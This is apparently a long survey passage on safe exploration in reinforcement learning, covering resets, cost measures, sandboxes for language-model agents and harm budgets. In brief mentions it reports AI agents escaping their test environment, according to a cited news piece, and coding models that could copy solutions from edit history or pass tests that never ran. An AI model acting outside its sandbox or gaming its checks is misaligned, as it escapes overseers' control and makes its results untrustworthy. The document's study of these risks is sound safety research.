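3. An agent that never jumps again has the same experience in both environments. By the No Heaven Assumption, its reward stays below the maximum. In the second environment it would therefore keep missing a better option, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
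4. The agent must therefore try every computable behaviour, again and again, in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring.
5. If one of these behaviours destroys the agent with a probability of at least $p$, the chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-p)^n$, which approaches zero. With $p = 0.001$, it is below 1% after 5,000 attempts.

The agent can escape destruction only if it eventually stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing much of its power to act. With perfect resets, the result would be harmless because the agent would still try everything, but each disaster would last only until the next episode.

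The theorem allows for some safe exploration. It doesn't specify when the destruction will happen, and it depends heavily on the second premise. A designer who knows that falls break robots can rule out the environment in which the eleventh jump brings a reward. A robot that is unsure which of two safe corridors is quicker can try both without risking permanent harm. An agent without resets therefore needs some such knowledge from outside, or must accept that it may never find the best policy.

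Cohen and colleagues propose getting the knowledge from a mentor, either a person or an existing safe system. Their idealized agent, *Mentee*, normally does what it expects to earn the most reward. To explore, it hands control to the mentor, more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of a handover falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as it can be trusted to avoid danger.

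The guarantee covers long-run reward, so it doesn't rule out an accident while Mentee acts on mistaken beliefs. If the mentor can recognize dangerous actions in time, Cohen and colleagues think it is better to have the mentor block them, as Saunders and colleagues did in video games. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them, and they might not recognize the danger if an agent began one.

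### Language-model agents

Language models that learn to use tools usually train in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives each rollout of a coding task its own virtual machine. The program prepares the task's files and software once and saves a snapshot, which it restores within seconds for each new rollout. It destroys the machine when the rollout ends. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster of about 160 computers that runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, so a fresh start for every attempt is practical even at a very large scale.

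Changes persist during a rollout, so if the model deletes a file, later commands can't use it. Running a command twice can also have a different effect from running it once, so Chang and colleagues' program repeats a failed command only if it can confirm that the first attempt never started.

Destroying the sandbox removes all the changes inside it, but it can't unsend an email, cancel a purchase or make someone forget a post. Some tasks need outside services, and Huang and colleagues let the designer decide which ones a sandbox may reach for each task. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a model had acted outside its test environment. Designers can avoid many lasting effects by giving the agent imitations of outside services, such as a mailbox that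 never delivers its messages.

### Three questions about a reset

Before relying on resets, a designer can ask three questions about each kind of violation: which effects does the reset restore, who pays for it, and what persists? Here are some examples:

| Violation | What the reset restores | Who pays | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated robot falls | The whole simulation | The designer, in computing time | No physical damage |
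| A robot arm knocks a cube off the table | The cube's position | The person who fetches it | A little wear |
| A robot arm breaks a glass | Only the arm's position | Whoever cleans up and buys a new glass | The loss of the glass |
| A language model deletes files in its sandbox | The files | The designer, in computing time | No loss of data |
| A language model emails a real customer | The model's copy of the mailbox | The customer, who never agreed to take part | The message and its consequences |

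In every row, the changes to the policy also persist after a reset. That is the purpose of training, but it means a reset won't remove bad behavior the agent has learned.

If the reset restores everything that matters and the designer bears the cost, violations are an ordinary training expense, and the designer can choose the reset rule that gives the fastest learning for the money. If resets need human help, each kind of reset should have its own cost, as Eysenbach and colleagues suggested but did not test. If other people bear the cost, or if serious damage remains after the reset, the designer has to prevent the unsafe action itself, with a safety filter, a mentor or a simulation of the outside world.

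## How environment design changes what a training run measures

Suppose a robot trains for 100,000 steps in each of two versions of the same room. In the first, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the robot completes 100 episodes. It enters a hazard three times per episode and stays there for 20 steps each time. In the second, the environment resets at the first unsafe step. The robot completes 500 episodes, which average 200 steps and all end in a violation.

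| Count | No resets | Reset at first violation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | 60 | 1 |
| Unsafe steps in the whole run | 6,000 | 500 |
| Separate entries into a hazard | 300 | 500 |

The run with resets looks 60 times safer by the first count and 12 times safer by the second, but less safe by the third. As with the falls and the overheating motor earlier, which run is safer depends on whether the harm comes from entering the hazard or from staying in it. Suppose both matter, and each entry adds as much harm as $h$ unsafe steps. The total harm is then $6{,}000 + 300h$ without resets and $500 + 500h$ with them, so the run with resets does less harm when $h$ is below 27.5.

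The policy trained with resets may still be more dangerous to use. That robot enters a hazard about every 200 steps, while the other enters one about every 333. Without resets, if the first robot also took 20 steps to leave a hazard, it would spend about 91 of every 1,000 steps in hazards, compared with 60 for the other.

### Cost per episode and cost per step

Ray and colleagues measure the final policy's return and use two safety measures: the final policy's cost per episode and the cost per step over all of training, which they call the *cost rate*. In their Safety Gym experiments, every episode runs for 1,000 steps, even after a violation.

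This fixed length makes the cost per episode easy to interpret. If episodes have an average length of $T_{\text{ep}}$ and a cost rate of $\rho_c$, the average episode stays within a limit $C$ when

$$\rho_c\, T_{\text{ep}} \le C.$$

A limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode allows the robot to be unsafe in one step out of 40 when episodes last 1,000 steps, but in one out of eight when they last 200. Ray and colleagues also rank any agent that meets the limit above any agent that exceeds it. This ranking works for their fixed-length episodes, but in the two-run example it would put the run with resets first largely because its episodes are short.

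The researchers prefer the cost rate to the total cost because they can use it to compare runs of different lengths. They acknowledge that a much longer run can have a low cost rate despite a bad start. For example, if all 5,000 unsafe steps happen early on, doubling the length of the run halves the cost rate without reducing the harm.

Their results show why the final cost is not enough to measure safety during training. Across 18 environments, PPO with an adjustable penalty finished training with 2.6% of plain PPO's excess cost over the limit, but its cost rate for the whole run was 24.5% of plain PPO's. Some of that cost was within the limit, and some came from before the policy had learned to stay within it.

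Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, includes tasks with and without a fixed episode length. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) used two of its navigation tasks, in which episodes always ran to the end, and one task in which a one-legged hopper had to stay below a speed limit and episodes could end early. A low cost per episode in the hopper task can mean only that the episodes were short.

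Environments also differ in what a unit of cost represents. A hazard in Safety Gym is a marked circle that the robot can drive straight through, while a pillar is solid, so the same steering error can lead to different numbers of unsafe steps. In some tasks in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, the cost grows as the robot goes deeper into a hazard. The length of a time step also depends on the robot. It is 0.05 seconds for the four-legged Ant and 0.008 seconds for a two-legged walker. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a limit of 25 per episode allows the Ant 1.25 seconds of speeding and the walker only 0.2 seconds.

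### Violations during training

CRAX includes a measure of how far a method exceeds the limit during training. Let $\hat{C}(t)$ be the average cost of a test episode after $t$ training steps. For a run of $T$ steps, the *cumulative violation* is

$$\frac{1}{C\,T}\int_0^T \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - C,\; 0\big)\,dt.$$

A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by 50% on average. If the limit were 25 and the costs in the two-run example stayed constant, the run without resets would score $(60-25)/25 = 1.4$ and the run with resets would score 0.

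Cumulative violation can detect instability that the cost rate misses. Suppose one policy always has a cost of 25 per episode, while another spends half of training at 0 and the other half at 50. Both have the same cost rate, but the first has a cumulative violation of 0 and the second has 0.5.

However, the measure ignores all harm below the limit, and it uses test episodes instead of the agent's training experience. Ray and colleagues argue against both choices. An agent may act more randomly in training than in a test, and its actions during training cause the damage.

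Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods on the easiest version of eight tasks, with ten random seeds each. In one task, a humanoid had to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods met the cost limit at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O, which raises its penalty while the agent violates the constraint, exceeded the limit of 25 by more than 25 on average. It also had the highest average learning efficiency across all the tasks, so a comparison of learning speed alone would have ranked it first.

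The other methods included two versions of PPO with an adjustable penalty, one of which adjusts the penalty more smoothly. The two versions performed similarly at the end of training, but the smoother one had less excess cost on every task where either version exceeded the limit. A table of final results would not have shown this difference.

Episode length may also have affected the humanoid result, because a fall ends the episode in that task. If each step has a cost of at most 1, an agent early in training that falls after 20 steps can't reach a total cost of 25, however fast it moves. Its measured cost can therefore rise as it learns to stay upright.

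### Long and short violations

Eckel and colleagues argue that a long violation is usually worse than several brief ones with the same total cost. The agent may also learn more from brief visits to the edge of an unsafe region, which show it where the boundary is. They therefore propose the *expected maximum of consecutive cost steps*:

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
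2. Take the highest of these values from each batch of episodes the agent collects.
3. Average the results over a third of the training run, or average only the highest ones to focus on the worst cases.

They tested this on a small navigation task with 50 steps per episode and a cost limit of 5. One method was CPO, and the other was WCSAC, which limits the average cost of the worst episodes. On the hardest version of the task, the measures disagreed:

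| Measure | CPO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rate over training | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Consecutive-cost measure, last third of training | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Cost per episode, final policy | 8.28 | 0.01 |

The agents were unsafe equally often during training, but in the last third, the longest violations lasted about 10 steps for CPO and 25 for WCSAC. Yet WCSAC's final policy was safer, and CPO's exceeded the limit. CPO would be preferable here for someone who cares about long violations during training, and WCSAC for someone who trains in a simulator and only uses the final policy.

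Because the measure divides by episode length, a single unsafe step at the end of a 10-step episode scores 0.1, while a 20-step violation in a 1,000-step episode scores 0.02. A quick reset can therefore make the score worse even though it cuts the violation short. Reporting the longest violation in steps or seconds as well would avoid this problem.

Batch size also matters. In the navigation task, CPO collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC only one. The worst of ten episodes tends to be worse than a single episode, which makes CPO's lower score even more convincing.

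In the hopper task, TRPO with an adjustable penalty had a lower cost per episode early in training than SAC-LB, which uses a different kind of penalty, but TRPO's episodes were also much shorter. Based on their own measure, which was 0.85 for TRPO and 0.76 for SAC-LB, Eckel and colleagues conclude that SAC-LB explored more safely at that stage. But TRPO's score came from the worst episode in each batch of ten and SAC-LB's from single episodes, which could explain the gap. Over the whole run, TRPO was unsafe in 17% of its steps and SAC-LB in 73%.

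These comparisons also used only three random seeds per method. In CRAX, the 95% confidence interval around a final score was about ±40% of the mean with three seeds and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds happened to produce similar scores, so their interval was narrower than the one from 20 seeds.

### The same tasks with soft and hard constraints

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) more directly tests the effect of changing a violation's consequences. The benchmark has six tasks in the engine of the video game *Doom*, and the agent sees only the screen image. In the *soft* version of each task, violations incur a cost that the agent must keep within a budget. In the *hard* version, the budget is zero, and a violation either ends the episode or has severe consequences within the game.

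They trained plain PPO, which ignores costs, and PPO with an adjustable penalty, with five random seeds each. Three of the tasks show how much the consequence of a violation matters:

| Task | Violation in the hard version | PPO reward, soft | PPO reward, hard | Adjustable penalty, soft | Adjustable penalty, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect items without touching lava | Ends the episode | 51.6 | 15.5 | 42.4 | 1.2 |
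| Climb down a cave without a damaging fall | Ends the episode | 243.4 | 38.4 | 147.2 | 194.4 |
| Deliver weapons without carrying too many | Agent loses all its weapons | 9.7 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |

Since plain PPO ignores costs, its results reflect only the change in the environment. Its reward in the lava task fell by more than two thirds, probably in part because an agent that touches lava after ten seconds can't collect items for the rest of the minute. In the weapons task, PPO learned to leave the heavy weapons alone without any cost signal, because overloading itself meant losing everything it had collected.

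The results for the adjustable penalty reflect both the new consequences and the zero budget. In five of the six tasks, the agent earned almost no reward in the hard version. In four of those five, it also had almost no cost, so a researcher who looked only at safety would have counted them as successes even though the agent barely did anything. In the sixth task, the cave, the agent learned to reach the bottom without falling once.

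Tomilin and colleagues suggest gradually lowering the cost budget to zero, but they did not test this. The two versions also measure cost on different scales for some tasks, so a fair comparison would test both policies under the same rules and count the same events.

### Starting states and survival bonuses

The state to which a reset returns the agent affects both what it learns and how good it appears. Experiments from 2020 in *Learning to Locomote* varied the starting postures of simulated walking robots. By default, every episode began in almost the same posture. The alternative was to draw each joint angle at random from a given share of its full range. These are the results for a two-legged walker, averaged over ten seeds:

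| Range of starting postures in the test | Return, trained on the same range | Return, trained on the default posture |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 2,459 | 2,459 |
| 30% of each joint's range | 2,359 | 644 |
| 50% | 1,793 | 199 |
| 100% | 585 | 10 |

The policy that scored 2,459 in the standard test could hardly walk when it started in an unusual posture. Training from a wider range of starting postures made it more robust, but slowed learning and lowered the return. The cheetah, which is stable even after it falls, did about as well after training from the default posture (2,118) as after training from the full range (2,002).

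If every fall resets a robot to the same easy posture, a low number of falls in training is weak evidence of how well it would cope after a push.

In the same experiments, the researchers also varied the survival bonus per step. With no bonus, the walker tended to fall forward. With a bonus of 5, it learned to balance but never took a step. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. To compare the policies fairly, the researchers removed the bonus from the test reward. Otherwise, a walker that stood still for 1,000 steps would have earned 5,000 from the bonus alone, about twice the return of the good walker in the table. In a task with a speed limit, the motionless walker would also have had no safety violations.

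The control frequency can also change the results. In these experiments, the hopper and the walker learned best when they chose a new action at every step, while the humanoid did best when it repeated each action three or four times. If the program records unsafe steps only when the agent chooses an action, repeating each action four times also cuts the number recorded to about a quarter for the same time spent in a hazard.

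### Resets across parallel environments

Modern simulators often run thousands of copies of an environment at once. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) show in *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that the timing of resets across these copies can affect learning even if the task stays the same.

Suppose 1,000 copies of the environment start together, each episode lasts 200 steps, and the learner updates its policy every 10 steps. The first update uses 10,000 steps of experience, but all of it comes from steps 1 to 10 of an episode. The second uses only steps 11 to 20, and so on. The learner gets no more data from the start of an episode until update 21, and the updates in between may have undone what it learned there.

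With *staggered resets*, the program first advances groups of copies of the environment by different amounts, for example 0, 10, 20, and so on up to 190 steps. Every update then includes experience from all parts of the episode. When an episode ends early, that copy waits until the next scheduled reset of a group, which saves computing time.

Bharthulwar and colleagues tested this with PPO on a simple chain of levels, each with one correct action. As they made the episodes longer, performance got worse with synchronized resets but stayed high with staggered ones. Synchronized resets also did worse when every episode started at the same level. Random starting levels helped a little, but much less than staggering. The advantage of staggering was smallest when the agent had to master each level before it could move on. They also report that staggering led to faster learning and better final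 performance on simulated robot tasks.

The result suggests that experiments on early termination may overstate how much it speeds up learning. If the environment resets whenever a robot enters an unsafe state, the copies soon reach different points in their episodes, because the robots fail at different times. When the comparison is with synchronized episodes of fixed length, part of the speedup may come from mixing early and late experience. Staggering the copies in both conditions would separate the two effects.

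Synchronized copies can also distort a plot of violations during training. If robots usually reach a hazard around step 150, the violations there appear in one or two of every 20 updates. The plot then shows repeated spikes even if the policy hasn't changed.

### Faults in the sandbox

For language-model agents, the environment includes the sandbox where the model's commands run and the programs that check its work. Failures in either can look like failures of the model. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, July 2026) describes such a case. When the team trained the previous version of its coding model, training often crashed and reward rose slowly. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. They then audited a sample of early rollouts and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

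Overloaded disks caused some of these failures. The machines had to store so many large software images that they constantly deleted files, and some sandboxes became too slow to finish in time. This made 6% to 7% of all rollouts invalid. In another 6% to 7% of samples, incorrect system settings caused the checking program to give the wrong result, which effectively reversed the reward. In the worst cases, a single fault left the model with empty responses for about 40 steps.

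After the team fixed most of these problems, the share of faulty feedback fell from about 16% to below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. The new version also used a different reinforcement learning setup, so the repairs may not account for the whole improvement. But the audit found specific errors that tuning would not have removed.

Errors like these can be even more misleading when violations are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 rollouts contain a violation, and a checker is wrong 6% of the time. On average, it flags 9.4 of the 10 real violations and 59.4 of the 990 safe rollouts, for a total of about 69. The measured violation rate is almost seven times the true one, and most of the penalties go to safe rollouts.

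A checker can also miss the behaviour it is supposed to measure. The KwaiKAT Team warn that a test program may appear to finish normally without running the intended tests. They accept an environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests are present and repeated runs give the same results. They also delete the project's edit history, because the model could copy the solution from it. Otherwise, a higher success rate might mean only that the model had become better at finding the solution there.

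### What to report

A reader can judge the safety of a training run much better if the report on it includes the following:

1. **The reset rule.** State what ends an episode, where the next one starts, and whether the learner treats the ending as a termination or a truncation. Give the average episode length as well as the maximum, since the average can change during training.
2. **Both counts of violations.** Give the number of separate entries into unsafe states and the total number of unsafe steps, over all training experience. Include any data the agent or its safety mechanism collected beforehand. If long violations are worse, add the length of the longest one in seconds.
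3. **The unit of cost.** Explain what a cost of 1 means, how long a time step lasts, and whether the cost depends on the severity of the violation.
4. **Costs over time.** Plot them against the number of training steps, and keep training costs separate from costs in test episodes.
5. **An evaluation under deployment rules.** Use the starting states, episode lengths and safety mechanisms that the agent will have in use, and leave out bonuses that only serve to help it learn. If the agent will have to carry on after a violation, the test should continue too. If any collision would be a failure in use, the test should count it as one, as in the study of collision budgets, even if training allowed several.
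6. **Errors in the environment.** Check a random sample of rollouts by hand, including some that the program marked as safe. Report how many had faults and whether the learner used them.
7. **Variation between runs.** Give the number of random seeds and the results of the worst run, because an average over several runs can conceal one that did most of the harm.

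## Weighing learning speed against harm during training

A cautious learner can do more harm than a reckless one if it takes much longer to learn. To compare methods, a designer has to add up the harm over the whole training run:

$$H = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_i w_i\, v_i(t).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach the required performance, $v_i(t)$ is the expected number of violations of kind $i$ at step $t$, and $w_i$ is the severity of one such violation. Entering a hazard and spending a time step in it can count as two kinds of violation, each with its own weight.

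### Three learners

Suppose three methods eventually reach the same performance, and every violation is a collision with a severity of 1:

| Learner | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Steps needed | Total collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Cautious | 4 | 400,000 | 1,600 |
| Filtered | 0.1 | 100,000 | 10 |

The cautious learner collides a fifth as often as the fast one but has 600 more collisions in total. It does less harm only if

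$$4\,T_{\text{cautious}} < 20\,T_{\text{fast}}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{T_{\text{cautious}}}{T_{\text{fast}}} < 5.$$

It would have to finish within 250,000 steps. The filtered learner takes twice as long as the fast one, but its collision rate is 200 times lower, so its total number of collisions is 100 times lower.

Failure rates usually fall as the agent learns, which changes the break-even point. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proves that if its method tightens the safety threshold in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total number of failures grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Suppose the totals for a fast learner and a cautious one both grow in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, and the cautious learner has a fifth as many collisions after the same number of steps. The cautious learner then does less harm unless it needs more than 25 times as many steps to learn the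 task. If it needs eight times as many, its total is $\sqrt{8}/5 \approx 57\%$ of the fast learner's. A designer therefore needs to estimate how the failure rate changes throughout training, since the initial rate can be misleading.

The filtered learner's total of 10 also leaves out any harm done while building the filter, as Recovery RL's ratios of successes to violations did. *Bresa* (2025), which trains a safety critic and a recovery policy for robots that touch their surroundings, shows how large that harm can be. In the best three of 12 training runs in a simulated maze, it averaged 236 successes and 148 violations over 500 episodes, compared with 31 successes and 261 violations for its baseline. But the data recorded beforehand contained 6,034 violations, about 40 times Bresa's average per run.

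### One irreversible failure

Now suppose that one collision in 1,000 destroys the robot, which is as bad as 10,000 ordinary collisions, and that training continues with a replacement. The average severity of a collision rises from 1 to about 11. The expected harm is about 11,000 for the fast learner, 17,600 for the cautious one and 110 for the filtered one, so the ranking stays the same.

Harm can vary widely between runs. The chance of losing at least one robot in $N$ collisions is $1 - 0.999^N$, which is 63% for the fast learner, 80% for the cautious one and 1% for the filtered one. If the filtered learner loses one robot, its total harm is 10,009, ten times that of a fast learner that loses none.

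This also assumes that all collisions are equally dangerous. A filter might prevent the minor collisions and miss the serious ones. If each of its ten remaining collisions had a one in ten chance of destroying the robot, the chance of losing at least one robot would be 65%, slightly higher than for the fast learner.

### When learning is both faster and safer

In many tasks, a designer can reduce harm without slowing learning, because many violations teach the agent nothing useful. In *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots*, Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated arm to insert a peg into a hole with a clearance of one millimetre. They counted a contact force above a set limit as a collision, and every collision ended the episode. They compared a reward that subtracted 10 for a collision with one that subtracted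 nothing. Both versions used the same reset rule, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty.

The eight controllers tested differed in how many settings the policy could adjust. The penalty reduced collisions for all eight, by 1% to 53%. For one of the best controllers, collisions in a 50,000-step session fell from 462 to 300, and the agent reached a reward of 100 after about 12,000 steps instead of 20,000. If collisions were spread evenly over training, the number before the agent reached that reward fell by about 60%, because it collided less often and needed fewer steps. Without the penalty, many agents kept colliding early, which cut their practice short.

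Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues then trained the two best controllers on a real arm, with the penalty. Training sessions for fitting a metal ring onto a bolt lasted 20,000 steps and averaged 34 collisions with one controller and 45 with the other. The penalty made training safer, but the arm still collided about twice per 1,000 steps.

In *Assured RL*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) removed a different kind of useless violation. Their agent had to navigate a small maze without touching the walls. It kept a list of permitted actions for each cell and deleted any action that caused a collision or led to a cell with no permitted actions left. They compared it with standard Q-learning, which received a reward of minus infinity for touching a wall.

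Over 1,000 trials, both agents learned about equally fast. The first agent's collisions levelled off, while the Q-learning agent kept hitting walls because it still chose some actions at random. In the maze's narrow corridor, two of the four possible actions hit a wall. Even after learning to avoid the walls, an agent that acts at random 10% of the time collides on about 5% of its steps there, which adds harm without providing new information.

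Permanently banning an action after one accident works well in a maze where the same action always has the same result. If results depend partly on chance, a single unlucky accident would rule out a useful action. A robot with continuous sensor readings also rarely returns to exactly the same state, so it has to recognize when a new situation resembles one in which it made a mistake.

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, train a model on the agent's own experience to estimate how many steps away the nearest failure is, and add the estimate to what the agent observes. In a small island world, a standard agent that had fallen into the water early on came to treat almost every state as dangerous, and learned to move back and forth between two or three cells near the start. An agent given its distance from the water explored further and learned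 to reach the goal.

In the larger experiments, the learned estimate improved both speed and safety. With CPO, the constrained method from the lava mazes, it reduced the number of times a simulated hand dropped the pen it was turning during training from 6,667 to 4,797, and raised the final return from 4,154 to 7,176. On a driving task, the success rate rose from 9% to 47%, while the total cost of collisions fell by about a quarter. The results varied a lot between the five random seeds.

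Better knowledge can also make a safety filter less restrictive. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for a train that must stop before a fixed point but has brakes of uncertain strength. At speed $v$ and a guaranteed deceleration $b$, the train needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. If the guaranteed deceleration is only 0.5 metres per second squared, a train travelling at 20 metres per second must start braking 400 metres before the point. Once measurements support a value of 0.8, 250 metres are enough. The train can then travel faster for longer, and the filter's guarantee still holds apart from a small, controlled chance of error in the measurements.

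### When caution slows learning

Speed and safety usually conflict when the designer makes the agent more cautious without giving it better information. Mani and colleagues found that giving safety a higher priority led to fewer failures but lower final performance for every method they tried, including their own. An earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), also found that a larger penalty for failure reduced violations but slowed learning.

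Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how caution can stop learning altogether. Their agent, CAP, learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Because the model may be wrong, the agent adds a margin to each predicted cost $c_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(c_t + \kappa\, u_t)\Big] \le C.$$

The number $u_t$ measures how uncertain the model is at step $t$, and $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. Ma and colleagues prove that if the margin is large enough, every policy the agent tries during training is probably safe.

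But the margin in the proof can be so large that no policy satisfies the constraint. On a grid with 64 states and four actions, the margin at 95% confidence is about $8.9/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ tries of an action in a given state, leaving out a further scaling factor. Reducing the margin to 0.1 takes almost 8,000 tries, or about two million steps for every action in every state. Ma and colleagues trained on a grid of that size for only 15,000 steps.

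They therefore adjust $\kappa$ after each episode in proportion to the difference between the cost and the limit, raising it if the cost was above the limit and lowering it if the cost was below. On the grid, this led to no violations in 100 simulations and almost the best possible reward.

They also trained a simulated cheetah with a speed limit and a racing car that was not allowed to skid. Neither earned much reward with $\kappa$ fixed at 10, and both often broke their limits when it was fixed at 0 or 0.1. With CAP, which adapts $\kappa$, the cheetah learned in 100,000 steps and exceeded its speed limit in an average of 1.7 episodes. PPO with an adjustable penalty reached a similar return after a million steps, with 108 such episodes. CAP's total was about 64 times lower because it needed a tenth of the steps and had a violation rate about six times lower.

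After 100,000 steps, PPO with the adjustable penalty had no violations, but only because its cheetah hadn't yet learned to run fast. Comparing harm after equal numbers of steps can therefore favour an agent that has learned very little. The same problem occurs with the car at the end of training, when PPO with the adjustable penalty had about as many skidding episodes as CAP (101 compared with 93) but a lower return than random driving.

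Several recent studies find similar conflicts:

- In *CHEQ-ing the Box* (2025), a robot had to learn to polish a surface. With limits on speed and force, a standard learner covered less than half of the task in its first 300,000 steps. It learned only when the limits were lifted. A hybrid method that gradually gave the learned policy more weight managed to learn safely.
- In CRAX, P3O learned fastest on average, but Tomilin and colleagues found that it also had the most excess cost on all but one of the tasks where any method exceeded the limit. When they varied the cost limit for one of the slower methods, tightening the limit by 10 lost much more reward than loosening it by 10 gained.
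- *SAGE* (2026), on robots that carry loads together, added a safety filter that cut collision steps from 127.5 to 1.9 per 1,000. The success rate fell from 67.3% to 59.3%. Better training behind the same filter raised it to 71.0%, with only 0.5 collision steps per 1,000, so the loss came at least partly from how the robots learned.

An agent can also learn safety and the task at different speeds. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) added a term to the reward to keep a robot away from obstacles. With this term, half of 30 training runs were free of collisions in tests at the first check, after 15,000 steps, and all were by 105,000 steps. Without it, nine of 30 runs still had collisions in tests after 150,000 steps, and the other 21 took a median of 120,000 steps to become collision-free. But at the end of training, the robots with the extra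 term reached the goal in only 93.5% of tests, compared with 99.0% for those without it. A designer who requires 95% success would have to train them further, so their early advantage in safety would not by itself show which method does less harm in total.

A conflict between learning speed and safety often indicates that the agent overestimates danger. *COP-Q* (2026) corrects overly pessimistic value estimates during training, which sped up learning on simulated walking robots while keeping them safe. In tests, the humanoid fell much less often than with the other methods. Before accepting slower learning for the sake of safety, a designer should therefore check whether better value estimates would make the slowdown unnecessary.

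### What counts as safe exploration

After OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, the AI researchers Evan Hubinger, Rohin Shah and Alex Ray debated what "safe exploration" should mean. Shah said that in machine learning it usually means the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident. For example, a self-driving car would train without a single collision. The engineers decide what counts as a mistake and use their knowledge to prevent it. Shah thought this made sense for current systems but not for very powerful ones.

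Hubinger objected that "accident" is too vague. It could mean a failure the model did not intend, which applies only to models with intentions, or anything that scores badly on the training objective, which would make every failure to generalize an accident. Hubinger preferred to define safe exploration as improving exploration across episodes. Within an episode, an agent may look around to find out which room it is in, because that helps it earn reward in that episode. Across episodes, the training algorithm makes the agent try actions that may lose reward now but improve later policies. On this view, exploration is safer if it loses less reward.

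Shah asked for a case that would count as one but not the other. Hubinger, who doubted that "accidental mistake" was a meaningful concept, did not give an example.

Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, expected the boundaries between episodes to matter less over time, since people learn without them. Ray also expected a gradual scale from good to bad outcomes instead of a sharp line around accidents. A robot arm that crashes into a table has had an accident, but a movement that wears out its joints is also worth avoiding. Ray thought that gains in learning efficiency were probably gains in safety for the time being, because agents needed so many collisions to learn to avoid a wall. Later, designers might have to make agents learn other skills more slowly so that they learn safety faster.

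Another participant suggested treating all the episodes as one long decision problem and looking for a learner with low regret. If a catastrophe would dominate the total regret, such a learner has to be careful anyway.

The three learners show where these views differ:

- **No accidental mistakes.** All three learners fail, since even the filtered one has ten collisions. If the aim is merely to have few mistakes, the answer depends on the measure: the cautious learner beats the fast one by rate but loses by total.
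- **Better exploration across episodes.** The ranking depends on whether the training objective includes collisions. If it doesn't, the fast learner looks best because it spends the fewest steps on poor policies.
- **Efficiency as safety.** Replacing the cautious learner with the fast one improves both speed and safety, as Ray expected. Replacing the fast one with the filtered one prevents 99% of the collisions but doubles the training time, so here the two aims already compete.
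- **Low regret.** Suppose each training step loses one unit of task reward and each collision costs $w$ units. The regret is $50{,}000 + 1{,}000w$ for the fast learner, $400{,}000 + 1{,}600w$ for the cautious one and $100{,}000 + 10w$ for the filtered one. The cautious learner is never the best choice. The filtered one beats the fast one if $w$ exceeds about 50.5.

Regret is the most useful of these for choosing a method, because it puts speed and harm on one scale. But it requires a numerical penalty for each violation, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most of the usual mathematical guarantees assume the agent can recover from every mistake.

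A standard guarantee requires only that the average regret per step approach zero. Suppose a run of $T$ steps has a $1/\sqrt{T}$ chance of a catastrophe at each step. The average risk shrinks as runs get longer, but a run of 10,000 steps still has a 1% risk at each step, so surviving the whole run is practically impossible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore multiplies together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step and requires the total risk beyond a mentor's to approach zero. The bound of $\sqrt{T}$ failures may be acceptable when failures only scratch a robot, but it would be useless if they destroyed it.

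### Setting a harm budget

A designer can turn the harm sum into a procedure:

1. **Estimate the severity of each kind of violation.** Use a common unit, such as the cost of an ordinary dent. If one collision in 50 breaks a gripper, and a broken gripper is as bad as 100 dents, the average severity is about 3. The three learners then have expected totals of about 3,000, 4,800 and 30. Harm that no repair can make good should have a separate limit on its probability over the whole run, because a finite price would allow the designer to trade it for speed.
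2. **Set a harm budget for the whole project before training.** It should cover trial runs, failed runs and the data for any safety mechanism. If building the filter causes 1,200 units of harm and ten tasks will use it, each task's share is 120. People who may suffer the harm should have a say in the budget.
3. **Choose the fastest method that fits.** Estimate the violation rate and the number of steps in a simulator, and use pessimistic values. With a budget of 500, only the filtered learner fits, at about 150 units including its share of the filter. With a budget of 5,000, all three fit, and the fast learner is the best choice. If none fits, the designer needs a better simulator, a better filter or an easier task.
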